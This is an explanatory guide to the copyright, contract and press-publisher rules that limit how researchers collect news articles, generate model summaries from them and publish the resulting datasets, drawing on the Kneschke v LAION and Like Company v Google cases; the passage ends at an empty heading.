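# Publishing news-based datasets and model outputs in AI research: copyright and licensing limits

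## What copyright and contract control in a dataset of news and generated text

Researchers who study journalism, or who train and test language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of writing), often use datasets of news articles. These may contain the full text or only details such as headlines, dates, and labels for topic or reliability. Publishers and news agencies own the copyright in most of the text. Many research groups now also pay to have a commercial model write part of the data, such as a summary of each article, and the company that runs the model sets conditions on how customers use the results.

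A group that wants to release a dataset of news and generated text has to satisfy three sets of rules, and complying with one does not satisfy the others. Copyright law restricts copying and publishing the articles. The terms of the news site, or of the database company that supplied the articles, restrict what the group can do with its access. The model provider's terms restrict what the group can do with the text the model returns.

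Suppose a university group downloads 20,000 articles from newspaper websites, stores them on a server, has a commercial model write a short summary and two questions for each, and posts the collection online, where other people download it and build on it. The legal position changes at each of these five steps.

### What copyright covers in a news article

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over its expression, which in an article is mostly the wording, but not over the facts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Does Copyright Protect?*, copyright does not protect facts, ideas, systems or methods of operation, but it may protect the way a writer expresses them. Article 2(8) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, denies protection to "news of the day" and to miscellaneous facts that are mere items of press information (text hosted by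 KEI).

If an article reports that a city council voted 7–2 to close a bridge after an inspector found cracks, anyone may repeat those facts. The copyright in the reporter's paragraph about the inspector kneeling in the rain to photograph the cracks belongs to the reporter or the newspaper. The Copyright Alliance, a group that speaks for rightsholders, accepts in *What Is Not Protected by Copyright Law?* that anyone may use the facts and ideas in a news article to write a new one in their own words.

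Ordinary news reporting contains plenty of expression that copyright can protect. The Copyright Alliance's *Copyright in Journalism and News Reporting* compares the opening sentences of two reports on the film producer Harvey Weinstein. One starts with a victim's anecdote and the other with Weinstein's domineering personality, and the choice of where to start is itself creative. But there is almost no other way to state the fact in a sentence such as "The council voted 7–2 to close the bridge." US lawyers say that idea and expression merge in such a case, and copyright gives the sentence little or no protection.

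Headlines are a borderline case for copyright. The University of California's guidance on US law lists titles among the things that copyright generally does not cover. The EU's highest court, however, has accepted that an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article can be protected if those words show the author's own creative choices. Releasing a dataset of bare headlines therefore carries less copyright risk in the United States than in Europe, and the risk for a dataset of dates, places and vote counts is fairly low in both.

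### Collecting and storing the articles

Copyright consists of separate rights, and the owner can license any one of them alone. The US statute, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, gives the owner separate exclusive rights to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it (translations, abridgments and other adaptations) and distribute copies to the public. The owner may also authorise others to do these things.

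Collecting articles engages the reproduction right, even if the group never shows them to anyone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) finds copying at almost every step of building a training dataset, including downloading files, moving them between storage media, converting them to new formats and making filtered subsets. Deleting the files afterwards does not change the analysis. The states that negotiated the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty of 1996 also recorded their understanding that storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction.

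Researchers clean web text by removing menus, buttons and counters, but a poorly written script can also remove the byline and copyright notice. The US Copyright Office notes that removing this information may fall under section 1202 of the US Copyright Act. That section applies only if the person removing the information knows, or has reason to know, that doing so will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

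The collecting can still be lawful, but the group needs either the owner's permission or a legal rule that excuses the copying. In the United States that rule is fair use, which courts judge case by case. The European Union and the United Kingdom have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of many works to find patterns. These exceptions require lawful access, meaning that the researcher has a right to read the articles. Copyright is territorial, so a copy made in Boston and a copy made in Berlin need separate justifications.

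A research group that breaks a website's terms may face a claim for breach of contract even where copyright law would excuse the copying. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025), which describes a large training corpus built to avoid such disputes, lists the restrictions that sites commonly impose: bans on automated collection, commercial use, derivative works, redistribution and use for machine learning.

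Copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. A researcher who clicked "I agree" when opening a subscription account has clearly made an agreement. US courts are more reluctant to find one when a script fetched a public page with a link to the terms at the bottom. A university library's contract with a news database is the strongest case of the three, because the library negotiated and signed it. Such contracts often limit bulk downloading.

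How far a contract can restrict uses that copyright law allows has long been disputed. Many American academics hold that federal copyright law displaces such contract claims, but courts have mostly disagreed. Bommarito and colleagues cite a survey of 279 cases in which courts most often let the contract claim stand. In *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, Desai and Riedl (2024) argue that if a text is readable on the web without a paywall, neither a site's terms nor a "do not train" signal in its code should count against a use that is otherwise fair. This is a proposal for courts to adopt, and a group planning a release today cannot rely on it. The EU and the UK settled part of the question by statute. There, a contract term has no force if it forbids copying that their research exceptions allow, but this rule does not extend to publishing the copies.

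### Having a model write from the articles

Sending an article to a commercial model makes another copy on a company's servers. A justification for keeping articles on a university machine may not cover sending them to an outside company, and a database contract that limits access to staff and students may forbid it.

A generated summary may contain two layers, the first being whatever the model carried over from the article. If the summary repeats a sentence, the publisher's copyright in that sentence continues. The reproduction right also covers versions that are substantially similar to the original, even if they don't copy it word for word. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that developers who abridge, rewrite or augment existing works while preparing data may also implicate the right over derivative works. One of its examples is a team that used human writing as "seeds" from which a model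 generated new training text. A two-sentence summary that reports the vote and the closure in new words takes only facts. A page-long summary that follows the article's order, keeps its quotations and mirrors its phrasing looks a lot like an abridgment. No fixed number of words separates the two, so a careful group keeps its summaries short and checks them against the source for shared wording.

In the United States, text the model added generally has no copyright owner. Copyright requires a human author, and in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. A prompt conveys what the user wants, but the system determines how the result expresses it. Revising the prompt repeatedly does not help, because the Office regards each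 attempt as another roll of the dice and copyright does not reward effort as such. Picking the best of several answers does not count as writing it either.

The Office leaves three openings for people who work with generated text:

- Someone who feeds their own writing into the system keeps the copyright in whatever part of it is still perceptible in the result.
- Someone who edits the result creatively owns the edits.
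- Someone who selects and arranges generated material in a creative way may own the selection and arrangement, though not the material.

In the imaginary group, an annotator who rewrites a clumsy question may therefore own the copyright in the changes, but one who only clicks "accept" or "reject" beside each question has a much weaker claim. That claim is perhaps to a share in the overall selection, if the choosing involved real judgment.

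This is the view of the agency that registers copyrights. Courts have the final word, and so far they have agreed on the central point, that copyright requires a human author. Karim (2026) notes in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that the US Supreme Court declined to review a ruling to that effect. That ruling concerned a work claimed to have no human contribution, so the harder question of how much is enough remains for later cases.

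Other countries mostly agree that an author must be human, but they differ on how much human input is enough. Korean guidance is close to the American position. Japan's guidelines consider the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection and any later corrections, so extensive prompting counts for more there. A Beijing court has protected an image based on the user's more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. The United Kingdom, Hong Kong, India and New Zealand go further, with statutes that name an author for computer-generated works. The British statute, from 1988, protects works that a computer generates without a human author for fifty years, and treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. It is unclear whether that person would be the researcher or the model company, and whether the provision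 applies to language models at all. In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that covered such works. A group that works in several countries may therefore find that its generated summaries are protected in some of them.

If nobody owns copyright in the generated text, Karim reasons, then training another model on it does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. The provider therefore controls the text mainly through its contract with the customer. Providers' terms commonly include a competing-model clause, which forbids using the service or its outputs to develop models that compete with the provider's own. The group accepted those terms when it opened its account.

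### Publishing the dataset

Posting the collection for download needs its own justification, separate from the one for making a private copy. European lawyers call this act "making available to the public". In US law, the closest equivalents are the rights to distribute copies and to display a work publicly. One practical reason for treating the two acts separately is that a private copy on a research server hardly affects the newspaper's readership, whereas a public file with 20,000 complete articles lets anyone read them without visiting the newspaper.

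Permission to analyse material does not by itself include permission to publish it. A publisher may let a university analyse its archive but not share any of the articles. The European and British exceptions for text and data mining mostly cover copying and leave little room for sharing. An American group would have to defend the public release as fair use separately, with a weaker case than for the private analysis. A supplier's contract may likewise allow unlimited internal analysis but ban redistribution, and a model provider's terms may let customers publish outputs but restrict what people train on them.

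The group will also want to attach a licence, a standard statement of what others may do with the dataset. Many choose one from Creative Commons, a non-profit that drafts free licences. CC BY allows any reuse with credit, and CC BY-NC allows only non-commercial reuse. A licence can pass on only the rights that the group holds. Under US law, copyright in a compilation or a new version covers only what its author added. According to the legislative history that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, that copyright "has no effect one way or the other" on the status of the earlier material.

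A CC BY label on the imaginary dataset covers the group's annotations, code and documentation, and its selection and arrangement of the material if those are creative. In the EU, it may also cover the separate database right, which protects substantial investment in gathering or checking data. The label does not license the articles or create a copyright in the machine-written summaries. CC BY-NC has the same limits. Barring commercial reuse may make a newspaper less likely to complain, but it does not replace the newspaper's permission.

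A newspaper's permission may not cover every article it has published. Many local papers run stories from news agencies, and a paper licensed only to print those stories usually cannot authorise a university to republish them. The University of California notes that US law requires a transfer of copyright or an exclusive licence to be in writing, so a freelance reporter who never signed either may still own the copyright in an article the paper published. Wikipedia has the same problem on a larger scale because its volunteers license their own contributions. Bommarito and colleagues point out that even the foundation that runs the site cannot change those terms on its own, and they left Wikipedia out of their corpus for fear of restricting later users.

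### Reuse by other people

Everyone who downloads the dataset copies the articles in it, so copyright law applies to each of them directly. Relying on the dataset's licence label is no defence in the United States, where a person can infringe without knowing it, although good faith may reduce the damages. The original group's justification does not cover later downloaders either. If the group relied on an exception for non-commercial research, a company that downloads the same file needs another legal basis for its own copying.

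The contracts mostly do not bind people who download the dataset. Someone who never visited the newspapers' sites has not agreed to their terms, nor does the model company's contract bind someone who has no account there. The group that released the dataset is still bound by its own agreements, so if it agreed not to redistribute the material, the supplier can pursue it for the release, however many people now have the file. Many people who reuse AI datasets do have accounts with the large providers, though, and have accepted the same terms themselves. Whether those terms cover text that someone else obtained from the model depends on their wording.

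The group can set its own conditions through gated access, releasing the data only to applicants who identify themselves and accept its terms. Each acceptance forms a contract between the applicant and the group. Gating does not replace permission for the articles, because sending copyrighted text to 300 approved applicants is still distribution. For the machine-written parts, gating may be the only way to hold users to any conditions in the United States, since there is no copyright to license. If an approved applicant leaks the file, the group can pursue the applicant for breach, but the contract does not bind a stranger who finds the leaked summaries.

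## Kneschke v LAION: a dataset made under the European research exception

A dispute over one stock photograph shows how courts apply European rules on when researchers may copy works for a dataset. Robert Kneschke, a Berlin photographer, sued LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that builds free datasets for machine learning, for copying one of his pictures while compiling a list of image links and captions. He lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, and the case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Pesch (2025), who published an English translation of the first judgment with a comment, calls that judgment the first German decision on text and data mining for machine learning, and probably the first in Europe.

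### How LAION built the list

LAION held its founding meeting in July 2021, according to the German text of the judgment, LG Hamburg (2024). Later that year it took an existing American dataset that listed the web addresses of images with a description of each. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and recorded the address and description of those that matched well enough. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion such pairs but not the images themselves, which users have to download from the links.

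Kneschke's photograph was on the website of an agency that sold licences for it. LAION downloaded the public, watermarked preview, since only buyers got the original without the watermark. The agency's terms barred "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" from the site for any purpose, including downloading and scraping. Kneschke asked for an injunction against copying the picture to build AI training datasets. He did not challenge LAION's publication of the link and the description, so the Hamburg courts did not have to decide whether it was lawful.

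### The two Hamburg judgments

The Regional Court accepted that LAION had reproduced the photograph without permission, and considered whether an exception in the German Copyright Act excused it. Section 44a, which covers transient and incidental copies, did not apply. LAION argued that its software deleted the files automatically, but the court said this happened only because LAION had programmed it that way. The download was also not incidental to the analysis, because it was a deliberate step taken beforehand.

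LAION won under section 60d, which permits research organisations to copy works for text and data mining. The court held that checking a picture against its caption was mining because the check produced information about correlations, which the statutory definition mentions. Creating the dataset also counted as scientific research, which the court defined as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. A dataset may add no knowledge by itself, but researchers often have to collect data before they can draw conclusions from it. LAION showed a research purpose by publishing the dataset free of charge for researchers to use.

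Kneschke also argued that the mining exceptions should not cover generative AI, because the legislators of 2019 had not had it in mind and the trained models would compete with photographers. The judges replied that compiling a dataset, training a model on it and using the model to make pictures are separate steps, and that only the compiling was before them. They reasoned that nobody compiling a dataset can foresee how well the later steps will work, so predictions about those steps are a poor basis for deciding whether the copying is lawful. They added that knowledge gained by mining could always be used in a competing model, so accepting the objection would ultimately abolish the exception.

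The court found the three-step test met for the same reasons. This test is a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU law. It allows an exception to apply only in certain special cases, and the exception must not impair the normal exploitation of a work or unduly harm its owner's legitimate interests.

Pesch approves of treating the stages separately but criticises the judges for doubting that the information in a digitised work can be clearly distinguished from its creative content, since copyright law depends on that distinction. Pesch would also count training a model as mining, unless the model ends up storing near-complete copies of items it was trained on.

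The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and went further than the lower court. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both section 60d and section 44b, the general mining exception, which anyone may use unless the rightsholder has opted out.

Because of the agency's terms, the Regional Court had left open whether section 44b applied. It leaned towards treating a ban in ordinary English as machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand such sentences. The appeal judges agreed that Kneschke could invoke the agency's ban as his own. But they required that a machine be able to interpret the ban as well as capture its text, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung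 eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's account of the judgment, the judges noted that generative systems with this ability came out only at the end of 2022.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software looked at one picture and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this check a model example of mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court would have to refer any open question about the underlying directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as poised to make such a referral. Zeitgeistish's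 *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. As of early December 2026, the appeal judgment stands but is not final.

### From photographs to news articles

The courts' reasoning does not depend on the work being a picture, because the German definition of mining covers the automated analysis of any digital work. Downloading 20,000 articles and using software to sort them by topic is closer to the everyday meaning of "text mining" than anything LAION did, because it involves finding patterns in text. Kneschke's argument about one picture and one caption would also be harder to make against software that compares thousands of articles with one another.

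The ruling on access also applies to news. The court found the preview lawfully accessible because the agency had put it freely online, and noted that LAION had not taken the original, which required payment. A newspaper's free articles are comparable to the preview, but a group that bypassed a paywall could not use this argument. A freelance reporter could probably invoke a newspaper's opt-out, as Kneschke could invoke the agency's.

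The case gives much less support to a group that wants to publish the articles themselves. The appeal judges found no harm to the normal exploitation of the photograph partly because the copying was purely internal to LAION. CMS warns that a dataset that permanently stores the works might be treated differently. The closest news equivalent of LAION-5B is a file of article addresses with dates and the group's own labels. EU case law already protects most linking, because a link to a work that its owner has put freely online does not normally count as making it available to a new public. But newspapers edit articles, move them or put them behind paywalls, so two researchers who follow the same list a year apart may get different texts.

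### Who may copy under Articles 3 and 4

Sections 60d and 44b are Germany's versions of two provisions in the EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. Other member states have their own versions, so courts outside Germany can treat the LAION reasoning as persuasive but are not bound by it.

Article 3, the basis of section 60d, covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, public libraries, museums and archives. They may copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for scientific research. Under the directive's explanatory recitals, lawful access includes subscriptions, open-access licences and material freely available online. A university whose library subscribes to a newspaper archive may therefore mine that archive.

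Researchers must store the copies with appropriate security, so a group could not leave its 20,000 articles in an open folder. Researchers may keep the copies for scientific research, including to verify results. Article 3 sets no deadline for deletion, so the group can keep the articles for as long as someone may reasonably need to check its findings.

Article 4, the basis of section 44b, covers mining of any kind by anyone, including companies. Users need lawful access here too, but they may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. A rightsholder can exclude material from the exception by expressly reserving the right to mine it, and for online material the reservation must be machine-readable.

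Under Article 7 of the directive, a contract cannot forbid copying that Article 3 allows. A database supplier may still take only the steps needed to protect the security and integrity of its servers, which could include limiting download speed. Article 7 does not protect mining under Article 4, so a company that has agreed to a contractual ban on such mining has to respect it.

Both articles allow "reproductions and extractions". Extraction means taking data out of a protected database. Neither article covers making the copies available to the public, so a research group that complies with Article 3 can still infringe copyright by posting the news articles for download.

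### Sharing copies with colleagues and reviewers

Section 60d(4) of the German Copyright Act lets non-commercial researchers make their copies available only to a specifically limited circle of people for joint research and to individual third parties who check the quality of the research. They must end this access once the joint research or the checking is over.

Suppose the imaginary group works with three colleagues in Munich and submits a paper to a journal. It could give the colleagues a password to the articles and let the journal's reviewers see the text behind a disputed label. It could not keep offering access after publication to anyone who asks. If a gated download has hundreds of approved applicants, each working on a separate project, they are hard to describe as a limited circle doing joint research.

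The directive's recitals leave uses for joint research and peer review to an optional research exception from 2001, which member states have adopted in different forms. A consortium with partners in several EU countries therefore has to check the national law of both the sending and receiving countries for each transfer.

### When a company pays, or later trains on the data

Research organisations qualify under section 60d if they pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in research, or act in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. LAION relied on its non-commercial purpose. Kneschke replied that AI companies had trained commercial systems on the dataset and that some of LAION's members worked for such companies.

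The Regional Court judged whether LAION's research was commercial by the activity itself, not by how LAION was organised and financed. It found the research non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. The court saw no sign that LAION had built the dataset to develop a commercial product of its own, which could have changed the answer. Companies' later use of the dataset did not matter, and neither did the members' paid jobs. The appeal court agreed. According to the press release translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), it considered access for everyone, including commercial providers, inherent in LAION's open-source approach. A university group therefore does not need to put a non-commercial licence on its dataset to rely on the research exception.

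A research organisation loses the exception if it cooperates with a company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Kneschke produced a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder appeared to promise a company early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The court did not decide whether such a promise amounts to preferential access, because Kneschke, who had the burden of proof, had not shown that the company had decisive influence over LAION.

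A research group keeps the exception if a company pays half the cost of its news dataset and receives the data on the same day as everyone else. If the company also gets the data six months early but has no say in how the group is run, the group probably still keeps the exception, since losing it requires the company to have both influence over the group and preferential access. A laboratory that the company controls would lose the exception if it gave the company its data first. The second arrangement is the least certain, because no judgment in the LAION case decided how much control a large sponsor gains in practice.

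A company that later trains on a list of links has to download the articles itself, which Article 4 permits only if the publishers have not opted out. German courts have not settled whether Article 4 also covers the training itself. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held, in a case the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, that section 44b covers copies made while assembling training material but not those made in training the model (headnotes in Gesetze Bayern, 2025). An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has since taken the view that Article 4 generally covers training (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The question also matters to university groups that train their own models, because Articles 3 and 4 share one definition of mining.

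### The opt-out and the closing of the web

The Hamburg judgments assess machine readability by the technology available at the time, so LAION's victory is less reassuring for new collections than it seems. LAION won under section 44b because software in 2021 could not interpret an opt-out written in ordinary language. Language models in 2026 can easily read a news site's terms of use, so a sentence such as "no text and data mining" on a legal page may well count as an effective opt-out. The EU's AI Act supports this reading, since it requires providers of general-purpose models to identify opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology.

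A detail in Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* may limit this. The agency's terms never mentioned text and data mining, so software would have had to infer that a ban on bots and scraping included it. A publisher that explicitly names mining makes its opt-out easier to recognise.

Publishers also have more formal tools, such as robots.txt, a text file at a site's root that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Pesch found that the magazine *Der Spiegel* used one to exclude named AI crawlers, and that the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had added a tag to its pages' code reserving mining rights under a published web standard.

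An opt-out has no legal effect on mining under Article 3, but it can still keep articles out of a research dataset, because many groups start from a shared web archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. It found that in one year, from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions closed off more than 5% of all the text in C4, a large public collection of web pages, and more than 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

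*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of the misinformation sites in the study did the same. A group that collects news through a crawler these sites block will therefore underrepresent reliable reporting in its dataset, even if every copy it makes is lawful. It can correct for this by collecting directly from the sites under Article 3, provided their servers allow its crawler.

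### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Outside the EU the answers change, most of all on commercial work and on sharing.

| Rule | Whose mining it covers | Can the owner exclude it? | Can copies go to other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions | No | Not under Article 3; some national laws allow limited sharing |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes, by opting out | No |
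| UK, section 29A | Anyone, for non-commercial research only | No | Only with the owner's permission |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, for any purpose except enjoying the work | No opt-out, but the effect of contracts is unsettled | Possibly, if recipients only analyse them |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone, for any purpose | No | To check results or for collaborative research |

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, in force since 2014, applies to individuals as well as institutions. The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, which makes the section a poor fit for a company-funded university project if the company wants the results for a product, even if it has no control over the university. Section 29A also has no equivalent of the German sharing rule. Passing a copy to someone else or using it for another purpose without the owner's permission infringes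 copyright. If a Berlin group and a Leeds group work on the same articles, the Berlin group can use the German rule for joint research to share its copies, but the Leeds group cannot send copies back without permission. The safest course is for each group to collect its own.

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, by contrast, allows people to use a work in any way necessary, as long as they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses or let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of its examples. Because the rule is not confined to copying, it may cover handing a collection to another team for analysis. It may not cover a public file of complete articles, since people can read them. The rule also excludes uses that unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and the standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis.

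Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for commercial purposes. The user must have lawful access, which rules out bypassing a paywall, and may not use the copy for anything else. Contract terms that exclude the exception are void. The sharing rule resembles Germany's, but companies can use it too.

Britain came close to adopting an exception like the EU's Article 4. In the consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favoured allowing mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless rightsholders opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against this, and Parliament required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects. Both appeared in March 2026. By then the government no longer had a preferred option, and it did not propose a new exception.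 Section 29A therefore still applies to British groups that mine news.

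## Like Company v Google: press publishers' rights and chatbot answers drawn from news

Unlike the LAION case, where the copies stayed inside the project, *Like Company v Google Ireland* (C-250/25) concerns text that a model writes from news articles and shows to the public. The case is pending at the EU's Court of Justice and is the Court's first on generative AI. A Budapest court referred it in April 2025, and Maciej Szpunar delivered the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November 2026. Advocates general are independent advisers who propose an answer before the judges deliberate. Their opinions do not bind the Court, though Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows them. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, still listed the case as under deliberation in late November 2026.

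### The dolphin article and the four questions

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising. The company claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini, infringed its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

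Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive created. This right lets news publishers established in the EU control whether "information society service providers", such as search engines, social networks and news aggregators, may copy their publications or make them available online.

Like Company's example is an article of 21 July 2023 about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, although a pool that size would hold 1,875. It also said that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics.

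The Budapest court asked four questions:

1. If a chatbot's answer shows text that partly matches a press article, and the matching part is long enough for Article 15 to protect it, does the answer make the article available to the public?
2. Is training a language model an act of reproduction?
3. If so, does the text and data mining exception in Article 4 cover it?
4. If a user's prompt quotes or refers to an article and the answer shows some or all of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced the article?

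### Training: a hypothetical question, answered anyway

Szpunar advises the Court to declare the two training questions inadmissible. The Court answers only questions that a national court needs answered to decide its case, and nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use Article 15 covers. He still discusses training for completeness, but warns that on such matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only".

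In that provisional view, developers reproduce works both when they prepare the data and when they train the model. But Szpunar concludes from the wording, context and purpose of the mining exception that it covers training. This goes further than the Munich court did in the GEMA case.

Article 4's conditions still apply. Developers may not take works from pirate sites or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's own control for site owners, as opt-outs. He thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The Hamburg appeal judges applied a similar test to LAION.

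The three-step test does not change Szpunar's conclusion. He finds that the exception is a special case, that training does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works, and that it does not unreasonably harm their owners. The second finding is the most open to challenge, because some publishers already sell training licences. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, extracted every claim the opinion makes about markets. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He weighs this against the considerable cost of negotiating licences one by one and the principle that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such.

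There is a good reason not to let lost licence fees decide the matter. An owner can offer a licence for almost any use, so hardly any exception would pass the test if a lost fee were enough to fail it. Publishers can reply that their market is real and growing, and that an exception that removes paying customers harms them in a way that losing hypothetical fees for uses such as private study does not.

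If the Court follows Szpunar, it may decide the case without ruling on training, which would leave that question for a later case, possibly a referral in the LAION dispute.

### When an answer reproduces the article

When a user asks about current events, Gemini searches the web, fetches pages and writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Google calls it grounding. Szpunar treats grounding as an online use of the articles, so the press publishers' right applies to it.

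An online use does not automatically infringe the right. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on the opinion, Szpunar holds that the right protects the investment in producing a publication and gives publishers no monopoly over the news in it. It covers the particular form in which an article tells the story. Retrieval may involve technical copies of the whole article, but those copies matter legally only in some circumstances. He identifies two ways for a chatbot to cross the line:

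- It reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or an effective block on scraping.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression recognisably, and so extensively that the reader no longer needs the original.

A chatbot's answer is not lawful merely because it rewords an article or because the article is free to read. Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly consent to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejects this because Google uses the same bots to collect pages for search and for the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results.

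The threshold for infringing the right to make articles available is higher. A chatbot generally infringes it when an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to queries about that article, so a single such answer would not be enough. The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

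The test seems to favour Google on the dolphin article. The summary was mostly invented and borrowed little of the article's expression. Szpunar also thinks Google appears to have adequate measures in place, but the Budapest court will have to decide that.

### Whether Article 15 reaches universities and dataset hosts

Article 15 does not apply to hyperlinks, individual words or "very short extracts", private or non-commercial uses by individual users, or scientific journals. The directive gives no word count for a very short extract. German law repeats the exclusions for short extracts and non-commercial use, and lecture slides from GRUR, Germany's intellectual property association, cite the directive's recital that they must not undermine the right. Protection lasts two years, counted from 1 January after publication, so in December 2026 it covers only articles published since the start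 of 2024.

Article 15 binds only information society service providers, which is the limit that matters most to researchers. EU law defines their services as ones normally provided for remuneration, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request. The remuneration need not come from the user, so a free website funded by advertising qualifies. A university that posts a free research file, with no advertising and no paid version, probably does not. No judgment has settled the point, but Advocate General Szpunar observed in an earlier opinion, summarised in the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), that press publishers' rights lack the general nature of copyright. When the Court decided that case in May 2026, it treated Article 15(1) as full harmonisation, which should stop member states from making the same right enforceable against universities.

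The non-commercial exclusion covers individual users, so it is of limited use to an institution. A doctoral student who posts summaries on a personal page fits it fairly well. An institute that runs a download service would do better to argue that it is not a service provider.

A commercial dataset host is in a weaker position than a university, because a company that stores files and sells premium accounts provides an information society service. It also cannot defend itself by saying that the articles were already free online. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) describes an opinion on Belgian law in which Szpunar says that a provider's reuse of an article its publisher has put online is a separate act within the publisher's exclusive right. Still, a host stores what its users upload, and EU law generally shields hosts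 from liability until they learn that a file is unlawful. A publisher that cannot use Article 15 against the university may therefore send a notice to the host, which may delete the dataset to avoid a dispute.

### Facts, extracts and close paraphrase in a dataset

Universities remain bound by ordinary copyright, which publishers often hold as well. Copyright can protect shorter extracts than Szpunar's test does, because his test is whether the reader still needs the article. The Court once accepted an eleven-word extract as protectable, though it was far too short to replace an article. A summary can therefore pass his test and still infringe copyright by reproducing a single sentence.

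Asking only for a fact, such as how the council voted on the bridge, takes none of the publisher's expression under either right.

Short extracts need more care. Many question-answering datasets store the sentence that supports each answer. This carries little risk for the sentence reporting the vote, but more for the one about the inspector in the rain. Article 15's exclusion for very short extracts is no defence to a copyright claim. The EU's separate quotation exception requires a purpose such as criticism or review, so it suits a paper that discusses three sentences better than a file of 20,000. Where the dataset does not need the sentence itself, it can give the sentence's position in the article and a link.

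Close paraphrase is the main risk in model-written summaries. Suppose a summary opens with the same scene as the article, follows the same order, keeps a quotation and ends on the same image, but changes most of the other words. A reader could skip the article, so the summary would probably fail Szpunar's test. The reporter could also claim that it copies the article's creative choices. Software that counts shared words catches copied sentences but misses close paraphrase, so someone has to compare a sample of the summaries with the articles.

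Twenty questions about one article can together retell it in order and detail, even if each is harmless alone. Checking the questions one at a time will not reveal this problem. A research group can reduce the risk by asking fewer questions per article and keeping to the facts.

Szpunar requires systematic recognisability because a chatbot's answers vary. The requirement works differently for a dataset, because a published summary is fixed and every downloader gets the same text. Even one close copy in a public file is already available to the public. Under his rule on access, a group that got around a paywall may have a problem with its copies even if it publishes only facts.

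### Objections from publishers and developers

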